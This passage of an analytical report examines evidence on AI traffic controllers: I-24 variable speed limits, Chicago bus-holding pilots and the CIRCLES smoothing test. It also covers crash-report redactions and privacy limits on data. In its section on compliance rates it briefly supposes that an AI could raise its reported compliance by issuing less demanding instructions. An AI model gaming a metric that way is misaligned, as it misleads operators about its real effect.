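Traffic was growing, so crashes on I-24 might have risen without the signs. Nearby highways without the signs give some idea of how much. The Tennessee Department of Transportation compared I-24 with parts of I-65 and I-40 near Nashville, using yearly averages from January 2021 to June 2023 as the baseline. In the following year, crashes rose by 13% on the other two highways and fell by 2% on I-24. I-24 therefore had about 13% fewer crashes than it would have had if they had risen at the same rate as on the other two highways, with an interval from 6% to 20%.

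This is better evidence for the signs than the 14% in the earlier table, since it covers far more crashes and doesn't require sorting them. But the result depends on which neighboring highway is used for comparison. Crashes rose by 20% on I-65 and 9% on I-40, so the estimated benefit would be 18% with I-65 alone and 9% with I-40 alone. The overhead signs also began to show lane closures on the same day as the variable limits, which may explain part of the difference. The AI controlled the speed limits for less than a third of that year.

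Results from elsewhere make a benefit of this size plausible. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports 22% fewer fatal and injury crashes per unit of traffic in Virginia, and 9% fewer rear-end crashes.

Gu and Han used a more elaborate version of the same idea. They fitted a statistical model to crashes on I-24 and three comparison highways, then used it to predict how many crashes I-24 would have had without the signs. Over two years, with the AI in control for about two-thirds of that time, I-24 had 14.0% fewer rear-end crashes and 3.2% fewer sideswipes than predicted. A larger effect on rear-end crashes makes sense, since the signs mainly warn drivers of queues.

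The numbers in this study are inconsistent. The model predicted 29 crashes with suspected serious injuries and the table lists 34, but the table also shows an 18.1% reduction, which would be right if the count were 24. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) repeats the 18.1% as a fall in all crashes. The total crash counts also conflict, which is a bigger problem. The crashes used for the predictions fell 15%, from 2,750 in the two years before the signs to 2,330 in the two years after, but the same study's yearly counts, in the table above, rose 3%, from 2,970 to 3,046. Until someone reconciles the two sets of counts, the 14% figure for rear-end crashes deserves little weight.

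### Crashes under the older rules and under the AI

None of these comparisons separates the effect of the AI from that of the older rules. The Tennessee Department of Transportation came closer by also splitting the results by period and comparing each period with the average for the same dates in two earlier years. The intervals here assume that crashes are independent.

| Period | Controller | Earlier average | Crashes | Change (95% interval) |
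|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 20 to Sept. 17, 2023 | Older rules | 448 | 369 | −18% (−27% to −7%) |
| Sept. 18, 2023, to Feb. 28, 2024 | Older rules, new software | 827 | 822 | −1% (−9% to +8%) |
| March 9 to Dec. 31, 2024 | AI | 1,528 | 1,283 | −16% (−21% to −10%) |

The department calls the second period the "initial" launch of its AI-based system, but at that stage the system followed rules that people had written.

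The first two rows show that an early result can be misleading. In November 2023 the State of Tennessee (2023) announced that crashes had fallen from 272 to 204 in the first two months, or 25%. The interval for that figure is 10% to 37%, which makes it statistically significant by the usual standard. Over the next five and a half months, the reduction almost vanished. The novelty may have worn off, or those two summer months may have had unusually few crashes by chance.

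The two periods under the older rules together had 7% fewer crashes than the earlier average. The AI period had 16% fewer, or about 10% fewer than under the older rules, with an interval from 1% to 18%. This interval is too narrow and overstates the evidence for the AI. The two periods under the older rules differed from each other by more than the AI period differed from their average, so something other than the controller was affecting the counts substantially. Drivers had also had more time to get used to the signs by the time the AI took over.

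The timing of the fall raises a further doubt. An appendix to the department's report counts 1,776 crashes from July 2023 to June 2024. If the two sets of counts come from the same records, subtraction gives about 5.1 crashes a day for the AI's first four months, the same as in the earlier years. The whole fall must then have come between July and December 2024, when the rate dropped to about 3.8 a day. Some police reports for the last months may not have reached the database when the analysts downloaded it. Gu and Han's later count fits this explanation better than a sudden improvement in the AI that summer. It covers a slightly shorter stretch of the highway and shows 3% more crashes from July 2024 to June 2025 than in the year before.

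Serious-injury and fatal crashes are too rare to show whether the AI affected safety. The AI period had 30 serious-injury crashes and eight fatal ones, compared with earlier averages of 27 and nine. The department estimates that the total cost of crashes rose by 14% and attributes the rise mainly to serious injuries. But by its own figures, three more serious-injury crashes would add about $4 million, less than the $13.2 million saved by one fewer fatal crash.

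The data were less encouraging than the impressions of staff at the traffic management center. One operator said there seemed to be fewer crashes from September 2023 to March 2024. The police-based count for that period was 822 crashes, against an average of 827.

### Travel times and value for money

The signs are meant to slow drivers down before a queue, so trips can be expected to take somewhat longer. In the AI period, the average westbound trip took 23.5 minutes, up from 21.9 in earlier years, according to the Tennessee Department of Transportation. Gu and Han found that peak congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier after the signs went live and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. They suspect the signs' cautious settings contributed. But traffic was also growing, and westbound peak trips had been getting about three minutes longer every year before the signs, but got about a minute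 shorter in the second year with them.

The department also estimates a much higher return on the project than Gu and Han do, at $4.98 in benefits for every dollar spent compared with $1.13. The department assumed a longer life for the equipment and discounted future benefits less. It also valued the crashes prevented at about $30 million a year, of which $13.2 million comes from preventing one fatal crash. Fatal crashes on I-24 fell from about nine a year to eight, while those on the neighboring highways stayed at seven. Chance often produces a difference this small, and Gu and Han left deaths out for lack of evidence. Both ratios cover the signs and other equipment as well as the AI, which accounted for less than a tenth of the department's $74.5 million cost estimate.

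### How long a proper test would take

Crashes occur 18.4 times a month while the system is active. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 14% fall in these crashes, a trial needs about 750 of them under the comparison controller. That takes 40 months per controller, or almost seven years if the two take turns. The 42-day trial would give each controller three weeks and about 13 such crashes, so it could detect only a fall of about 85% or more.

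Counting every crash in the police-based records, about 150 a month, makes much smaller changes detectable. A 42-day trial could then detect a fall of about 35%, and a trial with five months per controller could detect a fall of 14%. But the AI probably improves on the older rules by less than the effect of having signs at all. Detecting a 10% difference would take about ten months per controller, and a 5% difference more than three years.

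The Tennessee Department of Transportation ruled out switching the system off to collect data because it did not want to deprive the public of the benefits. That is a reasonable objection to a trial with blank signs, but not to a switchback trial, which would alternate between the AI and the older rules and show drivers variable limits every day. Both controllers were already running on live data in June 2024, one of them in shadow mode. If the department had chosen between them at random each night for two years, it would have recorded about 1,800 crashes under each, enough to detect a difference of about 9%. It could have compared warnings and hard braking within weeks.

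## How drivers and users respond to the controller

The effect of a posted speed limit or an instruction to hold a bus at a stop depends on how drivers respond, so the same AI can succeed on one road and fail on another. Zhang and colleagues trained the Nashville AI on the assumption that 5% of drivers would obey its speed limits.

### From noticing a sign to changing habits

A driver has to notice the sign, understand it and slow down. Over the following months, the driver may also start to drive differently in general, known as behavioral adaptation. Researchers need to measure each of these responses separately.

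| Link | What can go wrong | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A truck hides the sign | Eye tracking, or asking drivers soon afterwards what the sign showed |
| Understanding | The driver doesn't realize that a low limit means a queue ahead | Interviews and surveys |
| Compliance | The driver keeps up with faster traffic instead | Speeds of individual vehicles before and after the sign |
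| Adaptation | The driver comes to rely on the signs and watches the road less | Speeds, gaps and glances of the same drivers over months |

The losses at each step between seeing a sign and slowing down multiply. If 80% of drivers notice a sign, 90% of those understand it, and 30% of those slow down, only about 22% of drivers slow down because of the sign. If a trial finds no effect on traffic, the organizers need to know which step failed, since a brighter sign only helps drivers notice it. On a crowded highway, the effect can be larger than 22% suggests, because drivers who slow down hold back the cars behind them.

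Cameras track individual vehicles on 4.2 miles of I-24, and Zhang and colleagues point out that these data can show how people respond to traffic control. But compliance is hard to distinguish from ordinary braking, because a driver who passes a 30 mph sign and slows to 30 may have been reacting to brake lights. Analysts would need to look at speeds before the queue comes into view, and compare drivers who passed a lowered limit with drivers who passed a normal one in similar traffic. Alternating between the AI and the older rules in a switchback trial would provide such cases whenever the two set different limits.

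### The Chicago bus pilots

On the buses, a person delivers each instruction and the vehicle's movements show whether the driver followed it. The Chicago Transit Authority ran one pilot on Route 81 from October 17 to 21, 2022, and another on Route 66 from November 6 to 17, 2023. Holding buses shortens waits because uneven gaps make riders wait longer. If riders arrive at random, their average wait is

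$$\frac{\bar H}{2}\left(1+\frac{\sigma_H^2}{\bar H^2}\right)$$

where $\bar H$ is the average gap and $\sigma_H$ its standard deviation. With a bus exactly every 8 minutes, the average wait is 4 minutes. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 14 minutes, the average gap is still 8 minutes but the average wait rises to 6.25, because most riders arrive during the long gaps.

The software gave two kinds of advice. One came from a simple even-headway rule ("headway" is the gap between buses), which holds a bus for half the difference between the gap behind it and the gap in front. A bus 4 minutes behind the previous one and 10 minutes ahead of the next would wait 3 minutes, making both gaps 7 minutes. The other kind came from reinforcement learning, which also took into account the bus's position on its route and how many riders were probably on board, and balanced shorter waits at later stops against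 the delay to those riders. Fixed limits prevented excessive holding, and the even-headway rule was the fallback when the learned advice looked wrong.

On Route 81, driver shortages had been forcing the agency to cancel 15% to 25% of daily trips. An extra supervisor at the Jefferson Park terminal told drivers when to leave, sometimes up to four minutes early, and recorded each instruction in an app. On Route 66, two supervisors covered three stops where riders transfer from trains. They had no direct radio line to the drivers, so they met each bus in person.

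| Two weeks before → pilot | Route 81, morning | Route 81, evening | Route 66, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per day | 20.7 → 21.2 | 20.9 → 22.2 | 43.3 → 41.7 |
| Average wait (minutes) | 7.25 → 6.62 | 8.28 → 6.63 | 5.13 → 4.83 |
| Riders on board, 90th percentile | 56 → 54 | 65 → 55 | 60 → 57 |
| Run time in minutes, 90th percentile | 59.9 → 57.1 | 61.8 → 60.7 | 71.9 → 71.2 |

The Route 66 result is more convincing, although the improvement is smaller. Waits fell even though buses made fewer trips, and the pattern along the route fits the claim that holding was the cause. Compared with the period before the pilot, waits were unchanged or worse at stops ahead of the holding points, and shorter from those points to the end of the route. Better weather or lighter traffic would probably have shortened waits on both parts of the route. Rodriguez and colleagues found the same pattern in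 a sample of 3,154 transfers at six stops, where the 75th percentile of transfer times fell only after the first holding point. The paper's abstract mentions transfers from rail lines, but this sample covered only transfers between buses.

These gains come from the software and the staff together. Nobody controlled the gaps between buses on Route 66 before the pilot, and both routes received extra supervisors. The supervisors on Route 66 also turned eight late buses around before the end of the line, on their own initiative. On Route 81, the evening supervisor had been less effective than the morning one before the pilot, which may be one reason evening waits fell more. The results don't separate the learned advice from the even-headway rule, so the pilots cannot show whether reinforcement learning added anything to that one-line formula. Alternating the two kinds of advice by day would have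 tested this.

### Which drivers followed the advice

On Route 81, supervisors recorded instructions for 80 of the 158 trips observed, and 28 drivers left within 45 seconds of the instructed time. That is the 35% compliance rate, but only 18% of observed trips followed an instruction closely. It seems surprising that evening waits still fell by a fifth. Partial compliance may explain some of the drop, since a driver told to leave four minutes early who left two minutes early counted as non-compliant but still helped to even out the gaps. The additional evening trips and the extra supervisor probably explain some of it too.

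The 57% compliance rate on Route 66 uses a different definition of compliance. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated how long each bus should have stood at the stop given the number of people getting on and off. They counted a driver as compliant if the bus exceeded that time by more than a set margin, which only one in ten buses without instructions exceeded. About 10% of drivers who ignored an instruction could therefore count as compliant by chance, and so might drivers who held for only part of the instructed time. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the higher rate to supervisors enforcing the hold at the stop, but the looser definition may explain part of the difference.

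Drivers were less likely to comply when the instruction took them further from the timetable. Among Route 81 drivers who were told to leave three to five minutes early, everyone who didn't comply left later than instructed, and so closer to the scheduled time. The agency had told drivers it would not enforce punctuality during the pilot, but they had only one week to drop a habit their employer had enforced for years. Some drivers also thought leaving late would cut into their break at the end of the trip. On Route 66, some holding stops were just before a traffic light, which gave drivers a reason to go while it was green.

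In both pilots, drivers who ignored instructions tended to have more years of service than those who followed them. This agrees with a survey of drivers in Chile, cited by Rodriguez and colleagues, in which experienced drivers reported lower compliance. Experienced drivers may be more confident in their own judgment. But supervisors did not randomly choose which drivers to instruct, and junior drivers may have needed correcting in different situations, so the pilots don't show that seniority itself was the cause.

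### Why an average compliance rate misleads

Rodriguez and colleagues also cite a 2015 simulation by Phillips and colleagues, in which every bus had the same chance of obeying each holding instruction. With 50% compliance, the route still got 88% of the maximum benefit. When some buses never complied, the benefit dropped substantially.

A later instruction can make up for one that a driver ignored, so the effect of non-compliance depends on how it is spread among drivers. Suppose a route has four holding stops and drivers follow half of all instructions. If each decision is independent, only one bus in 16 ignores all four instructions, and most buses that drift out of place get back into position within a stop or two. If half the drivers always comply and the other half never do, the compliance rate is still 50%, but eight buses in 16 ignore all four. Each of these can catch up with the bus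 in front and stay there to the end of the line.

The Chicago results suggest a pattern between these two, because compliance depended on the instruction and possibly on the driver. The simulator used to train the AI modeled only the milder kind of non-compliance, so the training never included a driver who refused to hold at all.

An average compliance rate can also hide which instructions drivers ignore. Suppose a supervisor gives ten instructions, six to wait 30 seconds and four to wait 4 minutes, and drivers follow only the six short ones. Compliance is 60%, but the drivers have waited just 3 of the 19 minutes required by the AI, or 16%. An AI could even raise its compliance rate by giving less demanding instructions. In San Sebastián, Spain, the designers of one system limited how much the instructions varied, to reduce stress on drivers and improve compliance. That may have been worthwhile,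 but the compliance rate alone isn't enough to tell.

Compliance figures are more informative when reported separately for each driver and for small and large instructions, along with the share of instructed minutes that drivers held. Such reporting requires records that link instructions to individual drivers, which privacy rules may restrict.

### Early and late responses

People's responses to an AI controller can change in several ways and at different speeds. Drivers may pay less attention to new signs over time, but they may also comply more as they learn what a low limit means. If the signs often warn of queues that aren't there, drivers may stop believing them. In the 42-day trial, a weekday commuter would encounter the AI on 15 days and a once-a-week driver about three times, so a trial this short mostly measures how people respond to an unfamiliar system.

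Drivers' trust can also bias a switchback trial, because drivers can't tell which controller set the limit. Suppose 5% of the AI's low limits are false warnings, compared with 20% under the older rules. If the controllers alternate and give equally many low limits, drivers find that about one in eight is false, and they come to trust and obey both controllers equally. The trial then doesn't measure any benefit the AI's greater reliability would bring if it ran every day. If the AI were less reliable than the older rules, drivers would obey it more during the trial than they would if it ran every day. This carryover lasts for weeks, so dropping data from the first hours after each handover doesn't remove it. In Nashville the bias from false warnings would probably be small, since the two controllers gave them at almost the same rate.

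To measure the long-term effect of trust, an agency would have to leave each controller in charge of different highways for months. Following the same drivers over time would also help, but even the I-24 cameras don't readily allow that. In the data from a 2022 experiment there, the average vehicle track covered 311 meters and lasted 18 seconds (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*). Such a track can show how a driver reacts to the car ahead, but not whether that person drove differently a month earlier.

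There is little field evidence on how long adaptation takes, and it points to very different time scales. In Nashville, the reduction in crashes almost disappeared after the first summer, which would fit a novelty effect but could also be chance. The Chicago pilots lasted only one and two weeks, which was too short to show whether drivers would have given up the timetable habit. In the 2022 experiment on I-24, hired drivers doubled their use of an AI cruise control from one day to the next, partly because they had become more comfortable with it.

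### Taking back some of the safety

People who feel safer may take more risks, for example by following more closely or paying less attention. Suppose an AI's warnings would reduce rear-end crashes by 20% if everyone drove as before. If drivers then leave shorter gaps, which raises the crash rate by 10%, the net reduction is 12% (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). If drivers took a few months to change their behavior, a six-week trial could measure the full 20% reduction.

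The closest evidence comes from people driving near automated cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) describes a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which participants accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when interacting with an automated car. Soni and colleagues concluded that the participants were exploiting the car's defensive driving. That is a sensible response to a car that always yields, but it reduces the safety margin that the car's designers built in.

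*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) reviews a more reassuring experiment with nine drivers, in which following an automated car led to steadier traffic and a lower crash risk. It also cites a study in which people followed automated cars at shorter but less variable distances. Shorter gaps leave less time to react, but steadier gaps make hard braking less likely, so the net effect could be more crashes or fewer.

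Some of this research relies on a public dataset of traffic recorded by Waymo's vehicles. Monzer, Mahmassani and colleagues (2025) question whether the dataset is suitable for studying behavior, because Waymo processes the data by undisclosed methods, gives no error estimates and cuts the recordings into 20-second clips. These clips, like the short tracks from I-24, cannot show how a person's habits change over time.

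Average gaps can also change without drivers changing their behavior. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator experiment, found that a higher share of automated trucks reduced the portion of following time that people spent at short gaps from 28.5% to 18.1%. Drivers kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars throughout, so the drop came from following trucks more often, not from becoming more cautious. An AI that sets speed limits could cause a similar shift by changing how crowded each lane is. To detect real adaptation, analysts should compare gaps at the same speed and behind the same kind of vehicle.

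### The 100-car test on I-24

In the largest test of this kind, the main outcome was how surrounding drivers responded. From November 14 to 18, 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities working with carmakers and the Tennessee Department of Transportation, sent 100 specially equipped cars into morning traffic on I-24 to smooth out stop-and-go waves. These waves form when one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and so on down the line. A car that leaves a larger gap and keeps a steadier speed can absorb the braking ahead, so the people behind it have less reason to brake. The project's sponsors hoped for substantial energy savings, and CPS-VO's *Congestion Impacts Reduction via CAV-in-the-loop Lagrangian Energy Smoothing (CIRCLES)* puts the potential at 10% or more.

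In most of the cars, an AI trained by reinforcement learning operated the ordinary adaptive cruise control. It chose a speed and one of three following gaps, from 1.2 to 2 seconds, using the car's data and target speeds from a central server. Its reward in training depended on the fuel used by its own car and by the simulated human-driven cars behind it. In one simulation of congested traffic, putting the AI in control of 4% of the cars raised fuel economy by 9.1%.

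That simulator had only one lane, so nobody could cut into the gap that the AI had opened, as drivers often do on a real highway. The organizers worried about this and that slow driving might anger other drivers, according to INFORMS's *Massive CAV Experiment in Nashville Pits Machine Learning against Traffic Jams* (2023). They penalized the AI for leaving large gaps during training, and they adjusted the software every day in response to feedback from the roughly 170 people they had recruited to drive.

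These recruits also had to switch the AI on. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, report that it was engaged 38% of the time on Wednesday and 78% on Thursday. They attribute the increase to drivers being more comfortable with the automation and the cars receiving traffic information more reliably. The daily log that Jang and colleagues published seems to conflict with the second explanation, because it lists a server that responded slowly or not at all on Thursday.

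The data cover one week. On Monday, more than 80 cars ran their standard cruise control. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday, and the AI ran from Wednesday to Friday, with software changes each day. Jang and colleagues judged that traffic varied too much for comparisons between days to show the AI's effect on energy use, so they compared vehicles by their distance behind the nearest car with the AI engaged. Close behind such a car, speeds varied less and vehicles burned less fuel per second than further back. Jang and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

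- Vehicles close behind an engaged car also drove more slowly. A car that goes 10% slower and burns 10% less fuel per second uses exactly as much fuel per mile.
- The AI may have been on mainly where traffic was already smooth. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), which describes a Toyota in the test, explains that the driver could first engage its controller only above 20 mph, and that a close cut-in or hard braking ahead could switch it off.

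The second problem also affects an observation by Lee and colleagues. On Wednesday morning, an area of unusually high fuel use coincided with a cluster of cars whose AI was off. The inactive AI may have let the congestion grow, or the congestion may have caused the AI to switch off. Their maps of the whole highway show that the cars did not eliminate the waves, but Lee and colleagues had not expected so few cars to do so.

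The most detailed evidence comes from 40 minutes with the Toyota, which used hand-designed formulas instead of reinforcement learning. As it drove through one wave, speed variance was 52% lower among vehicles up to 400 meters behind it than among those up to 1,400 meters in front. The standard deviation was about 7 mph behind the car and 10 mph in front. In a lane without a controlled car, the same wave did not weaken.

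| Distance included behind the Toyota | Change in speed variance |
|---|---|
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
| 1,000 m | −22% |
| 1,200 m | −11% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

The benefit faded with distance because the drivers behind drove steadily only while the car in front did, and new oscillations began about 600 meters back. The +5% change at 1,400 meters, in the last row, also depends on which vehicles ahead serve as the comparison. It becomes −34% if the comparison includes only the 200 meters in front of the Toyota.

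*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a secondhand summary of a post from Berkeley, gives a later and higher figure of 15% to 20% energy savings. That figure applies to traffic around the controlled cars, not the whole highway, and no later analysis can supply the comparison that the test lacked.

A switchback trial could have supplied the comparison, because this kind of response seems to disappear quickly. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that in an earlier experiment on a circular track, the traffic wave came back once the controlled car returned to human driving. The organizers could have tossed a coin every half hour to decide whether all the cars would run the AI or their standard cruise control, and dropped the first few minutes of each block from the analysis. Five mornings from 7 to 9 contain 20 such blocks. With ten blocks for each controller,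 the test could have reliably detected only a large saving, about 1.25 times the standard deviation between blocks, but the comparison would not have depended on where the AI happened to be switched on.

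## How access, privacy and regulation limit the evidence

The organizers of the 2022 test on I-24 had the state's cooperation, logs from their own cars, and cameras along the road. Most people who want to check an AI controller have none of these. Without the logs, they can't tell what the AI did before an accident. Even the organizers of a trial can't tell which drivers changed their behavior unless they have records of how individual vehicles moved. A trial also can't show the result of an action that the rules forbid the AI to take.

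### Who can see the records

Suppose the 42-day trial takes place on a stretch of highway, and a car crashes there. To judge whether the AI contributed, an investigator needs to know which controller was in charge, what speed limit it showed, how fast the vehicles approached and what the police found. Several organizations hold these records.

| Record | Who holds it | What outsiders usually get |
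|---|---|---|
| Controller log (commands, overrides, software version) | The site's operator and the AI's vendor | A summary, if either publishes one |
| Data from inside vehicles | Carmakers, fleet companies and owners | Very little without consent or a court order |
| Roadside tracks of vehicles | The highway agency or a university | Occasionally a public dataset of short tracks |
| Police crash reports | Police and state agencies | Counts, and sometimes reports without names |
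| Federal reports on automated vehicles | The reporting company and NHTSA | A monthly file with some fields redacted |

The federal reports don't cover crashes of human-driven cars under a speed limit set by an AI. The police record these crashes but don't normally note which controller chose the limit, so only the agency's own log can link a crash to the controller.

Whoever holds the logs can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a vendor runs the 42-day trial at ten sites with an AI that has no effect on delay, and daily delay has a standard deviation of 2 minutes. On average, the best of the ten trials will show a saving of about 0.95 minutes, and there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant saving. A reader who sees only the best trial can't tell that there were nine others. If vendors had to register every trial before it began, readers would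 at least know when results were missing.

### Federal crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, NHTSA has required named carmakers and fleet operators to report certain crashes if automation was on during the impact or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road.

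Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs a tow. Companies must report less serious crashes of these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the automated vehicle hit something, or if no other vehicle was involved. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

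In May 2026, NHTSA proposed keeping its crash-reporting order unchanged for three more years (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The agency expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, which it uses as an early warning of defects. It declined requests to add mileage, near misses and details such as signal timing, mainly because of the extra work for companies. The federal files can therefore show that a company had 50 crashes, but not whether it drove one million miles or ten million in that time. NHTSA can demand the mileage in an investigation, but everyone else has to rely on what companies such as Waymo volunteer.

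Crash counts also depend on how many crashes each company learns about. On its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* data page, NHTSA warns that some cars transmit detailed data right after a crash, while other makers may hear of one only if the owner complains. Suppose two Level 2 systems each have 100 reportable crashes over the same distance. One maker learns of 95 because its cars transmit data automatically, while the other learns of 40. The first system then looks more than twice as dangerous, although both have the same crash rate.

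The public files give the month and year of each crash but not the day, which helps protect the people involved. It also rules out the simplest outside check on a switchback. If a fleet alternated daily between two versions of its software, nobody could tell from the files which version was driving during a given crash.

### Redacted reports

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. They have to mark the specific passages of the narrative they want to protect. NHTSA withholds those passages until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid, so a redaction doesn't mean the agency has accepted the claim.

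Tesla uses these exceptions far more than other large carmakers. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, found that Tesla redacts all three fields on nearly all its driver-assistance reports, including 99.9% of the narratives. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Tesla may have more driver-assisted mileage than any other carmaker, so its reports are among the most useful for studying how such systems fail.

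*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in the United States in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. The software might have stopped them by mistake or because the drivers no longer responded. These explanations call for different remedies, and the public record doesn't show which is correct. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same problem about three other deaths.

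A company can have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since a detailed crash narrative may tell competitors how its software makes decisions. Federal law also forbids NHTSA to release valid trade secrets, even to state governments. But other carmakers publish their narratives, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that Tesla has now removed the redactions from all 17 narratives about its automated taxis. Electrek judges that the software was not at fault in most of the crashes but finds a few worrying, so the redactions had hidden evidence both for and against Tesla.

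NHTSA sees the full reports, but they can arrive late. In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency told Tesla that it was investigating numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more before the reports. Such delays make the latest months in any crash count look safer than they were. An investigation doesn't necessarily make the details public. After NHTSA requested data on eight incidents, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked the agency to keep marked material about them confidential.

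Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, welcomed the 2025 decision to keep the reporting program but criticized the new version for dropping some reports and doing little about underreporting. The order lasts three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. A separate planned rule, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, would identify measures for predicting and tracking the safety of automated driving. If those measures include mileage, outsiders could calculate crash rates for every company.

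### What an analysis loses without individual traces

Privacy rules create a different gap in the evidence. Measuring compliance and adaptation requires records that follow individual drivers past a sign and over several weeks. Even without names, these records also show where someone lives, works and goes at night.

Agencies often publish only average speeds, which can hide a large effect. Suppose 100 drivers pass a sign that has just lowered the limit. If fifty slow down and the other fifty, who had been driving more slowly in another lane, speed up to overtake them, the average may not change.

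| | Before the sign | After the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 50 drivers who obey | 65 mph | 55 mph |
| 50 drivers who pass them | 55 mph | 65 mph |
| Average | 60 mph | 60 mph |

If fifty cars travel at 55 mph and fifty at 65 both before and after a road sign, the average stays at 60 and the distribution of speeds doesn't change, even if every driver has changed speed by 10 mph. Only linked traces would show those changes and that half the drivers were overtaking the other half. If all the drivers instead started at 60 and then split into a faster and a slower group, the distribution would reveal the split. Agencies that can't release traces should therefore publish more than the average.

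Linking also makes estimates more precise, because each driver is compared with themselves. If a driver's speeds before and after the sign have a correlation of 0.8, an analysis that doesn't link them needs five times as many drivers to estimate the average change equally well. This loss is tolerable on a busy highway, where drivers are plentiful and weather affects them all anyway, but it would matter a great deal for the 28 bus drivers who closely followed an instruction on Chicago's Route 81.

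Some systems keep traces but give each vehicle a new random identifier every day. Analysts can compare speeds on either side of a sign, but they can't tell whether a commuter responds less in the sixth week than in the first, or whether the same people are on the road from one day to the next. If cautious drivers start avoiding the highway on days when the AI is in control, average speed rises there even though nobody drives faster.

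Deleting traces after a short time can destroy evidence before other records show that it is needed. Suppose an agency erases vehicle tracks after seven days but receives police reports after thirty. By the time analysts learn of a crash, the tracks that would show how it developed are gone. The agency could automatically save the few minutes around any sudden stop, but it would also need to save some minutes of ordinary traffic so that analysts could compare them with the crashes.

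### Privacy law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person whom someone could reasonably identify, which includes license plates and usually detailed location traces. Replacing plates with codes doesn't normally take the data outside the law if someone still has the key that links them. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data may not count as personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. A university that receives coded traces without the key might benefit from this ruling, but researchers can sometimes identify a driver from a month of commutes alone.

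The GDPR allows this kind of research, and a highway agency can often rely on its public duties instead of consent. The law also lets researchers reuse data and keep it longer than usual if they protect it. But it limits collection to what a stated purpose requires, and large-scale monitoring of public places requires a written risk assessment. Organizers who decide before the trial to study habits over six weeks can justify linking trips over that period. If they decide this only afterwards, the agency may never have collected the links or may already have deleted them.

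The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind, but it does have one for event data recorders, which store a few seconds of data around a car crash. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Others need consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic safety research. Researchers who use the research exception may not disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle identification number.

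Even with full access, these recorders provide little evidence about AI-set speed limits. Most current recorders store data from about the last five seconds before a crash, during which a car at 60 mph travels 440 feet. The Nashville signs are about half a mile apart, so the record would reach back to the last sign in only about one crash in six. A federal rule issued in December 2024 lengthens the period to 20 seconds for future vehicles, which would raise the share to about two in three at the same speed. Neither version records how the driver behaved the day before. Many newer cars continuously send data to their makers that could be used to study earlier driving, but the 2015 law doesn't cover those data. Access to them depends mostly on state law and each company's terms.

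### Panels, secure rooms and added noise

Researchers could obtain long traces from volunteers. A few hundred drivers could agree to share their location and speed for six months, which would show both compliance and changes in habits. But volunteers may comply at a different rate from other drivers. Suppose 5% of drivers join the panel, and 60% of them obey the signs, compared with 20% of everyone else. Compliance would then be 60% in the panel but only 22% among all drivers. Adjusting for age or mileage won't remove this error if drivers who are more willing to join are also more willing to obey. Researchers can still compare two controllers fairly within the panel, as long as the controller in charge is chosen at random.

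A secure data room avoids this bias because it can hold everyone's records. Approved researchers analyze the raw traces on a protected computer, and staff check each result before releasing it. But few teams get access, so few people can find mistakes in a published analysis. Staff also commonly withhold small counts, because a count of one may identify somebody. If they withheld every count below 10, they would release the number of near misses in the 42-day trial but not the number of accidents.

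Differential privacy allows anyone to see the results but adds random noise to them. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a set factor:

$$P(\text{result with the person's data})\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{result without them})$$

A smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy but requires more noise. For a count, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 × *k*/*ε*, where *k* is the most that one person can add to the count. In the 42-day trial, a weekday commuter drives on 15 days while the AI is in control. If each driver can add at most one near miss a day, *k* is 15, and with *ε* = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 21.

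The trial records about 420 near misses under the AI, and chance alone gives that number a standard deviation of at least 20. Adding noise of 21 roughly doubles the variance, which reduces precision as much as discarding half the data. That may be acceptable for near misses, but the same noise would completely obscure an accident count of zero or one. Reducing *k* to 1 would lower the noise to 1.4, which is still larger than the expected number of accidents in the trial. Differential privacy therefore works well for publishing counts of frequent events but poorly for rare ones.

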